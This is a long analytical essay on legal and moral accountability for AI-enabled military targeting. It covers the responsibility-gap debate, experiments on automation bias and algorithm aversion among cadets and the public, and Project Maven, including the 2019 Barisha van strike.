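# Accountability for AI-enabled targeting after humans withdraw from conflict areas

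## How AI picks targets, what withdrawal removes, and who can be held responsible

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine-learning software to find, identify, rank or track what an armed force may attack, whether or not a person approves each strike. Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza, as have the armies fighting in Ukraine and US forces in Iran. Armed forces use it because drones, satellites and phone intercepts yield far more data than analysts can review, and software can sort through it in minutes.

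Many of these strikes hit places where the attacker has few or no people. When a strike kills the wrong people, someone has to find out what happened, decide whether anyone was at fault, and settle what the families receive. AI makes it harder to determine who was at fault, and with so few people there, it is also harder to discover the error at all and for the families to reach anyone who could compensate them.

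### The steps of a strike

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a version with six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, reduce several such doctrines to four phases and warn that in practice the phases overlap and loop back. A finer division is more useful for working out who did what. In an invented example, an air force wants to kill the commander of a rocket unit and believes that he sleeps in a certain house in a certain town.

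Targeting starts with collecting data. Drones film an area, satellites photograph it, an intelligence service gathers phone locations, and an old database supplies past records of each building. The next step is detection, which means finding a launcher, a truck or a person in the images. Analysts used to do this by eye, but image-recognition software can now do much of it.

Then someone nominates a target by proposing that a particular man or house go on the list. AI matters a great deal at this step. Blanchard and Bruun describe how software can compare a person's pattern of life (where he goes, whom he calls) with the patterns of people already under suspicion, and flag him if they correlate. But a correlation shows only that he resembles them, and a commander's driver or brother might resemble them too.

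Verification is supposed to catch that. Analysts look for separate evidence that the man is the commander and that he is at home, and they try to establish who else is inside. Software is used here too. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a listed person reaches a given place. But if phone data also put the man on the list, the air force learns from the alert where he is but gains no new evidence that he is the commander.

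A commander, often with a lawyer available to advise, approves or refuses the strike after weighing the likely civilian harm against the military gain. Planners choose the weapon and the time, and an aircraft carries out the strike. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the weapon, and some commentators hope that AI will make estimates of harm to nearby people and buildings more accurate.

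Last, analysts assess the damage, again using software if they have it. In a battle damage assessment, they work out whether the strike destroyed its target. In a civilian harm assessment, the military examines whether its strike killed or injured civilians. This requires different evidence, because an overhead image can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it.

This process can be quick. For unexpected targets, doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) has a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target and engage, where "fix" means to determine the target's position.

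### Recommending and deciding

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the mission execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support can be used in every phase. They also explain that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system kills no one unless a person believes the output and acts on it.

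A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that air-defense systems running on simple rules can count as autonomous weapons. A machine can also move between categories. The US Patriot missile system, Blanchard and Bruun's borderline case, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself.

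Decision-support tools also differ from one another. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates tools that gather and display battlefield data, such as the TITAN ground systems, from tools that propose courses of action, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project built on language models. With the second kind, an officer no longer has to think of the options but has to find a reason to reject them, perhaps many times an hour. Human approval can mean anything from an hour's study to a click. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, think that officers in this position increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the underlying intelligence. That is partly an empirical claim, and experimenters have tested people for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output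 when one's own evidence should have raised doubt.

### What withdrawal takes away

An armed force has three ways to remove its people from the area it strikes. It can strike from a distance, with a missile or with a drone whose crew sits in another country, while friendly troops remain near the target. It can pull its ground troops out of the country and keep attacking from outside, in what American officials call over-the-horizon strikes. Or it can replace soldiers with machines, so that a drone or a ground robot watches a road that soldiers used to patrol. The motives for all three overlap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, noted that uninhabited systems offer military results without politically unacceptable friendly casualties.

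The consequences overlap less. Firing from far away moves the shooter, but a patrol can still visit the target house before a strike and the crater afterward. Withdrawing troops removes both the patrol and its base. A robot on the road can still provide some useful street-level video, but it can do little to interview residents.

People on the ground supplied at least five things. They could check a target by sight and notice evidence of civilians, such as a school sign or washing on a line. They knew local informants, who could tell them that a rocket commander had recently moved out and a family had moved in. Informants also lie, sometimes to settle a feud, and an officer who meets them regularly is better able to detect this than one who reads their messages abroad. After a strike, soldiers could inspect the damage, count the dead, check the rubble for weapons, and interview witnesses.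 A base also gave families a place to file a claim with someone who had the authority to take it.

A force that loses the sight check and its informants is more likely to strike the wrong target, and without the inspections, interviews and claims desk, the mistake is less likely to be discovered. A force that visits fewer strike sites will also tend to confirm fewer civilian deaths, so its official record can improve while its targeting gets worse.

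Distance also has advantages, such as giving a drone crew hours to make a decision that a soldier under fire may have to make in seconds. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler accepts that remote systems can allow more time for verification and reduce errors. Filler also doubts the common claim that drone crews feel nothing, since long surveillance often leaves them feeling closer to their victims than artillery crews did. But Filler worries that the people who kill no longer face any risk themselves, so restraint has to come from the institution. Long surveillance is also a poor substitute for asking the neighbors about a target, though it is a fair one for checking the target by sight.

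### What the attacker owes before the strike

Under the law of war, the principle of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

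Article 57 adds a duty to take feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimizing, civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if the harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

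The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified, and Israel is not a party. The core duties still bind these states because they are also customary law, which applies regardless of what a state has signed. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that publishes guides to the law of war, cites Rule 15 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law for the duty of precaution. The ICRC notes that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

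The better reading of "feasible" seems to be that an attacker who, after withdrawing, can no longer resolve a doubt about whether a target is civilian has to hold fire, because the presumption of civilian status still applies when checking is difficult. Soldiers who have left can no longer walk past a house to check it, so a more generous reading would lower the standard. An army could then reduce its own obligations by withdrawing. Woodcock and Dorsey see a similar danger in speed, because once thousands of machine-assisted target nominations become normal, commanders and lawyers may come to judge what is "feasible" against that tempo.

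Formally, using software does not reduce these duties. The ICRC holds that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

### Five levels of responsibility

Much of the argument about AI in war comes from people meaning different things by "Who is responsible?"

| Level | Who answers | Condition | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crime | The person who ordered or carried out the attack | A guilty state of mind, such as willfully attacking civilians | Trial and prison |
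| Command responsibility | A superior | The superior knew of a subordinate's crime, or had information that should have revealed it, and failed to prevent or punish it | Trial or disciplinary action |
| Military discipline | Anyone in the chain of command | Breach of orders or poor performance, under the force's own rules | Reprimand, demotion, loss of command |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke international law, whether or not any one person is guilty | Reparation, including compensation |
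| Ex gratia payment | Nobody, formally | The government chooses to pay | Money without an admission of liability |

Suppose the house had held a family and no rocket commander. The analyst believed the software's match, and the pilot believed the analyst. Neither willfully attacked civilians, so a murder-like charge is unlikely to succeed, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness would be enough. The general can be held responsible for failing to prevent or punish a crime only if a subordinate committed one, and the software is not a subordinate. The state owes compensation only if its forces broke a rule, and they broke none if they took every feasible precaution and still made the mistake. The government may pay the family anyway, but the payment would not establish who erred.

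Military discipline has the lowest threshold, since a force can remove an officer it has lost confidence in without proving a crime. Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when negligence causes her ship to collide with another. The Navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could be trusted while she slept. An army could apply the same rule to a general whose staff trusted bad software.

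So people can be killed by mistake with nobody liable, and that was true long before machine learning. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AI makes such cases more common or creates a new kind.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when people are harmed and no one meets the conditions for blame or punishment. Matthias (2004) introduced the phrase in *The responsibility gap*, which argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual establishes who has control. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, whoever lit it is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this division fails for learning machines because they change their own rules in use,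 so the manufacturer can no longer predict their behavior, and the operator never could. With neural networks, it is also impossible to inspect the system and read what it has learned.

The obvious remedy, having a human check each output and take responsibility for it, can defeat the purpose of the software. Matthias makes this point in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, which was built for places without an expert pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The same is partly true of targeting. Armies buy this software because their analysts cannot read everything, so no analyst can redo all of its work. But an analyst can check one nomination thoroughly, or ten, and somebody chooses how many each analyst gets.

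Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he asks who should be tried. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and they could not have predicted what a machine that learns would choose. The commanding officer's orders did not determine what the machine did. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the control of the adults in charge but not enough to bear the blame. He concludes that sending such machines to war would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death and the relatives of the dead deserve to know who killed them and why.

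Who can be held responsible depends largely on how autonomous the machine is. Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Software that ranks houses for an officer is also far less autonomous than an aircraft with its own motives. But Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision, and asks whether we can blame a fighter pilot who shoots because an AI display marked a friendly aircraft as hostile. This is the version relevant to decision support, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have free will, because the pilot decides to fire but relies on the display to identify the target.

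Others deny that there is a gap. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, holds that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Filler goes further and treats every supposed gap as the product of an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Commanders must be able to foresee the effects of what they use, so those who field a system they cannot predict are to blame for fielding it. This seems right, but it changes the charge from killing a particular family to adopting a tool. Many people will have helped adopt that tool, some of them years before the strike and most of them outside the command that carried it out.

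### The moral crumple zone

Matthias and Sparrow fear that nobody will take the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fears that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it.

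Elish's main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on the level in an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, even though its own report described systemic problems and plant managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks. Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 and in a March 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman and the safety driver was the one who faced possible criminal charges.

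The analyst who approves a target nomination is in much the same position as that driver. But armies may not behave like power companies. An army investigates itself, and may prefer to protect its analyst along with its software and its generals. Filler expects the generals to benefit most, by claiming they lacked the knowledge or control to be held responsible, and calls this "moral car washing."

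### Do machine logs help?

AI could arguably make it easier to hold people responsible for strikes. Human judgment under stress has never been transparent, and an officer's memory of why a house looked suspicious is poor evidence a year later. Software can record which data it used, what it recommended, which options it discarded, who saw the result and how long they looked at it. Filler argues that such an audit trail can give investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants armies to build in logs that link each stage of a system's life, from data collection to review after the strike, to named people or teams, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source years later.

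Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how an output came about, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. Even a perfect log provides only traceability if there is no prosecutor, court-martial or claims office to act on it.

Woodcock and Dorsey doubt that even the tracing gets easier. Systems that combine many sources and several models behind a single interface obscure how information reached the person deciding, which makes it harder to establish what that person knew or ignored. Both sides can be right because they are talking about different evidence. A log can prove that a warning about the house appeared on the analyst's screen for four seconds, but not that the analyst took it in. For a neural network, the log will contain the inputs and the score but no reason for the score that anyone could question.

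The log also belongs to the force that carried out the strike, which decides who may read it. It contains only what the sensors and databases contained. If the database listed a house as a rocket commander's, the log will show that, and an investigator who wants to know who really lived there will still need to ask someone on the street.

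## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's target advice

An officer who approves a machine's target nomination can fairly be held accountable for the strike only if they could have rejected the nomination and would have rejected a bad one. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, is the opposite of automation bias and can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct data from their own combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

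### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Two studies use the same game. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, built it for a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Players look at an aircraft and use the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail to decide whether it belongs to their own military or an adversary's. They play five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, the last five of which are harder. Players get either 10 or 7 seconds, and something covers part of the aircraft.

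In each real round, the player gives an answer and then receives advice from a teammate, either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers describe some teammates as extensively tested and trained and others as still in training, and they randomize whether the advice is correct. The player can then keep or change the first answer, except in a few rounds where the advice never arrives and the first answer stands. This pre-post design lets the researchers see which players changed their answers after the advice.

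Players changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their likelihood of switching depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate a 20 percent chance of switching for people with the least background, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 players got both knowledge questions fully right. Players also switched more in the harder rounds. Some of the advice was good, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

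That survey ran in 2022. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same game to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 original players who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their minds roughly 60 percent as often as those players, whether measured by the switching rates in the paper's text (0.065 against 0.116) or in its summary tables (0.14 against 0.23). The tables show the share of all advised rounds in which a player switched. The text's figures are about half as large, probably because they use a different denominator. For the original players, the rates in the text are 0.121 for AI advice and 0.111 for human advice. These add up to the table's 0.23, as they would if Kahn and colleagues had divided both by the total number of advised rounds.

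The cadets also switched more often for a well-tested adviser than for one still in training (rates of 0.085 and 0.046 on the text's measure), but it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public switched at almost the same rate for well-tested advisers as for those still in training (0.117 and 0.114). An army would want its officers to behave like the cadets here, provided that what it tells them about the testing is true.

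To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, where a player could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Many of these rounds had good advice, so this error could not occur in them. In the rounds with bad advice, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

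The cadets' advantage may be partly due to their being better at the game. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend the guess. But the cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training in AI and in decision-making helped, but say they cannot prove it.

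The paper's result on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. It reports that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of the easier rounds and the cadets in 44.4 percent, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But it counts advice as followed only if the player switched to match it. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (702 players, five rounds each, an AI adviser 45 percent of the time). So it seems to include rounds in which the AI gave the same answer as the player. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. This counting method would, if anything,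 make the automation bias figures too low.

### When there is nothing left to check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants identify targets from memory, without a guide. In the first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and it disagreed with the participant at random half the time.

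When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their decision about whether to kill went against their first identification in 61.9 percent. Their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Participants who reversed had been less confident at first, and they were no more confident afterward. Those who first identified allies reversed less often than those who first identified enemies, so participants were somewhat harder to persuade to kill than to persuade not to.

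Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants to make a grave decision on poor evidence, and say they were not modeling how armed forces identify targets. The evidence was poor because participants could not look at the symbol again or find out whether the robot had been right the last time.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) showed cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and pulling out an object, which might be a rifle or a camera. The cadets had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a label like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of 54 cadets in August 2024. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for 27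 other cadets in September and again found no significant effect. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.

The second group was too small to support many firm conclusions. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, but even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, and some participants complained that nothing felt urgent.

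Still, the two experiments are reasonably consistent. People mostly relied on what they saw when the object was in view, but deferred to the robot when they had only a fading memory of it. A drone operator watching a man carry a rifle across a yard is in much the same position as the Australian cadets. An analyst abroad who has to confirm from phone records that the man in a certain house commands a rocket unit is closer to Holbrook's participants, particularly if nobody is left in the town to ask.

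### Soldiers judging strikes

For the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion." Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

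This seriously undermines the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer proposes, which Shereshevsky rightly says legal scholars have often made without evidence. But people who approve fewer of a machine's strikes do not necessarily catch its mistakes. A soldier who rejects one recommendation in three out of a vague distrust of software will reject good and bad ones alike. It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. More detail may have helped participants judge the recommendation, or it may only have made the recommendation more persuasive, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which poor explanations increased misplaced trust. People in a study may also take more care than tired operators do. Press reports from Gaza described reviews lasting seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

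Research on senior officers has so far asked about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to find out which ones matter. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left a human some control and came under international oversight. An officer with these preferences can still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift.

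Experience with a particular machine might matter more than opinions about machines in general. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command center, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. They then had to choose among five options for trading soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths, which was sacrificing the civilians.

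About half the cadets moved toward that advice, whether it came from a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The others did not, often reasoning that soldiers had signed up for the risk and civilians had not. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again, most of them back to their original one. Because the dilemma has no agreed right answer, the study can measure changes in the cadets' answers but not whether those answers were wrong. The study, by Tossell and colleagues, also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it cannot rule out that some cadets reconsidered simply because they were asked again.

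### How many errors survive review

Suppose software nominates N targets, a share e of them wrong, and a human reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that pass is

N × e × (1 − c).

If 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and a reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors, the reviewer misses 70 of them (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.7). These numbers are invented, as are the others in the table.

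| Illustrative case | N | e | c | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 70 |
| Five times the nominations, equally good review | 5,000 | 10% | 30% | 350 |
| Five times the nominations, hurried review | 5,000 | 10% | 10% | 450 |
| Better software, less alert reviewer | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 45 |

In the third case, the number of nominations grows but the staff does not. A team with 500 hours can spend half an hour on each of 1,000 nominations, but only six minutes on each of 5,000. If shorter reviews cut the share of errors caught from 30 to 10 percent, 450 wrong targets pass. Most of the increase comes from volume alone. To hold the number at 70, the reviewers would have to catch 86 percent of the errors in a fifth of the time per nomination.

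The catch rate is unlikely to stay fixed as the pace rises. Horowitz and Kahn's players relied more on advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with worse views, so the study doesn't show how much the deadlines contributed. To illustrate the difference in volume, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At the starting rates in the table, the first would approve 7 wrong targets a year and the second nearly 1,300. Shereshevsky is more worried about the correct nominations, because armies have often spared lawful targets when they lacked the capacity to find and hit them all, and software removes that limit.

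The fourth case is better for civilians than the first, since 45 wrong targets pass instead of 70. But the reviewer stops only 5 errors, while an earlier reviewer stopped 30, so the signature on each approval means less. Kahn and colleagues cite some evidence for this pattern, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

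The formula also shows why aversion is a poor substitute for judgment. A reviewer who rejects 30 percent of all nominations at random will catch 30 percent of the errors, like the reviewer in the first case, but will also reject 270 good targets. Of the 700 strikes that remain, 70 are wrong. That is 10 percent, the same error rate as the software with no review. An army needs to know how much more often its reviewers reject bad nominations than good ones, and it cannot learn this from their overall approval rate.

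### From the experiment to the targeting cell

Players in the aircraft game commit to an answer before they see the AI's, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the machine's nomination first and has no earlier answer to defend. The machines in the aircraft and robot experiments were also wrong about half the time, which should have made them easier to distrust than a system that is right for weeks. Both differences suggest that the West Point figures are too optimistic for war, though nobody has measured by how much.

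A machine's work may also be harder to review than a colleague's. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, describe an experiment in which people watched the beginning of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68 percent of the time when a human expert was flying and 58 percent when an AI was, and they did not notice the difference in their accuracy. Experience with people's mistakes seems to help only partly in anticipating how software fails.

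Some failures never come up in these studies. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-enabled workflows can narrow the options long before a commander realizes there was a choice to make. An officer who can reject a bad nomination on the screen will find it much harder to object that a school is missing from the map, or that the software discarded a less harmful target an hour earlier.

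The experiments also leave out the pressures that an organization puts on an officer. The cadets at West Point played a game for about 12 minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit, with no general waiting for their answer. A real reviewer may be on the tenth hour of a shift, with a quota, or under standing orders to accept any nomination above a certain score. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior people write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with those senior people and not with any bias in the operator. An experiment on individuals can't detect that fault, so an investigator would have to read the orders.

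### Whom the public blames

People will form a view about who was at fault whether or not the reviewer could have caught the error. In a study by Christen and colleagues, participants decided under time pressure where to send a drone, while either an AI or a human expert advised them or made a choice they could veto. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human expert but less morally responsible. This combination is awkward for people who supervise the AI, who Christen and colleagues warn risk becoming "moral scapegoats," much as Elish feared.

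Other studies find that people are willing to blame the machine itself. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions made with AI, in which respondents assigned blame and liability equally to the AI and to humans. These findings may not apply to war, and results from studies of car crashes conflict. One study found that people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, while another found that they judged the automation more harshly. Opinion about the weapons is more settled. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, and in every country fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of six military uses of AI. The survey did not ask whom people would blame when something went wrong.

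*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes the experiment closest to a targeting decision. Participants read about a drone strike that might stop a terrorist attack but endangered a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI about equally for either choice. If superiors react as those participants did, an officer who doubts a nomination has a personal reason to approve it anyway.

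## Project Maven in Syria and Somalia, from 2017

Project Maven is the US military's best-known program for finding targets with AI. American forces have used it since December 2017, so survivors and bereaved families could have spent years asking who was at fault. Researchers can't count the mistakes of Maven's users as they can those of volunteers in an experiment, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

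### From drone video to Maven Smart System

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed giving the work to computer vision software, which recognizes objects in images. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book about the project, describes an early demonstration in which a start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, approved the project in April 2017.

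Developers train a model to mark objects in new video by giving it many images in which people have already marked the objects, and adjusting it until its marks agree with theirs. They trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military strikes. When the software marks a vehicle, the operator learns that a vehicle is there, but not who is in it or where it is going.

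At first, operators saw these marks in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would build it, but Google's employees protested in 2018 and the company did not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built what became Maven Smart System. The map now combines about 179 data feeds, which can include images, intercepted signals and public sources. Manson says the language models added more recently speed up the steps that lead to a decision, but do not find targets in the images.

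A user who approves a detection may be confirming that the software identified an object correctly, or agreeing that someone should attack it. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Ukraine, from 2022, the two approvals belonged to different armies. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and sent the Ukrainians "points of interest," each with a time and an approximate location, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. Kraus explains that the Americans chose the term to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, an average of one every five and a half minutes. If a detection was wrong, each army could point to the other's role, since the Americans had not fired and the Ukrainians had not found the target.

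Detections were often wrong in the early years. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first models below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's human analysts correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. These figures don't separate missed targets from false ones, and the difference matters to civilians because a farmer could be killed if the software marks his tractor as a tank. The 2024 figures are also old for a technology that has improved quickly, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for the current system.

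The military has been more forthcoming about speed. The 18th Airborne Corps has claimed that about 20 people using Maven could do the work of some 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* reports a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to as many as 5,000 with newer AI. These figures measure output, and an army could reach them while its share of wrong targets stayed the same or grew.

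Maven was in use at more than 60 sites in 2018. Every regional US command now has it, NATO bought its own version in 2025, and US forces have used it in the war with Iran. In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that by the end of September Maven Smart System become a program of record, a permanent program with stable funding. According to Bloomberg (2026), he also promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability for performance. These measures would help if they let the Pentagon trace bad software to whoever supplied or approved it.

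### The van at Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special operations forces flew by helicopter to Barisha, a village in northwest Syria, to raid the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

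Shabibi identifies the vehicle as a van carrying Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. According to Barakat, they were farm laborers who had finished work at an olive press, and the friends were driving him home. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right hand.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute before the strike from a confidential Pentagon report, which NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just engaged combatants. The van turned toward the compound and drove 165 meters without any attempt to ward it off. American soldiers were about 344 meters ahead when it turned. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 meters in front of the van. NPR calculates that even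 at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The aircraft then hit the van, and when the men fled, US forces fired at them again.

Maven's detection was apparently correct, since there was a van, and an accuracy test would have counted it as a success. The mistake came during verification, when people had about a minute to work out who was inside and mistook three men for attackers. The software may have contributed by drawing attention to a van that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or it may have helped by giving the commander a little more time than if the van had surprised him. Shabibi's account of the raid does not include the time of the alert, so it is impossible to tell which.

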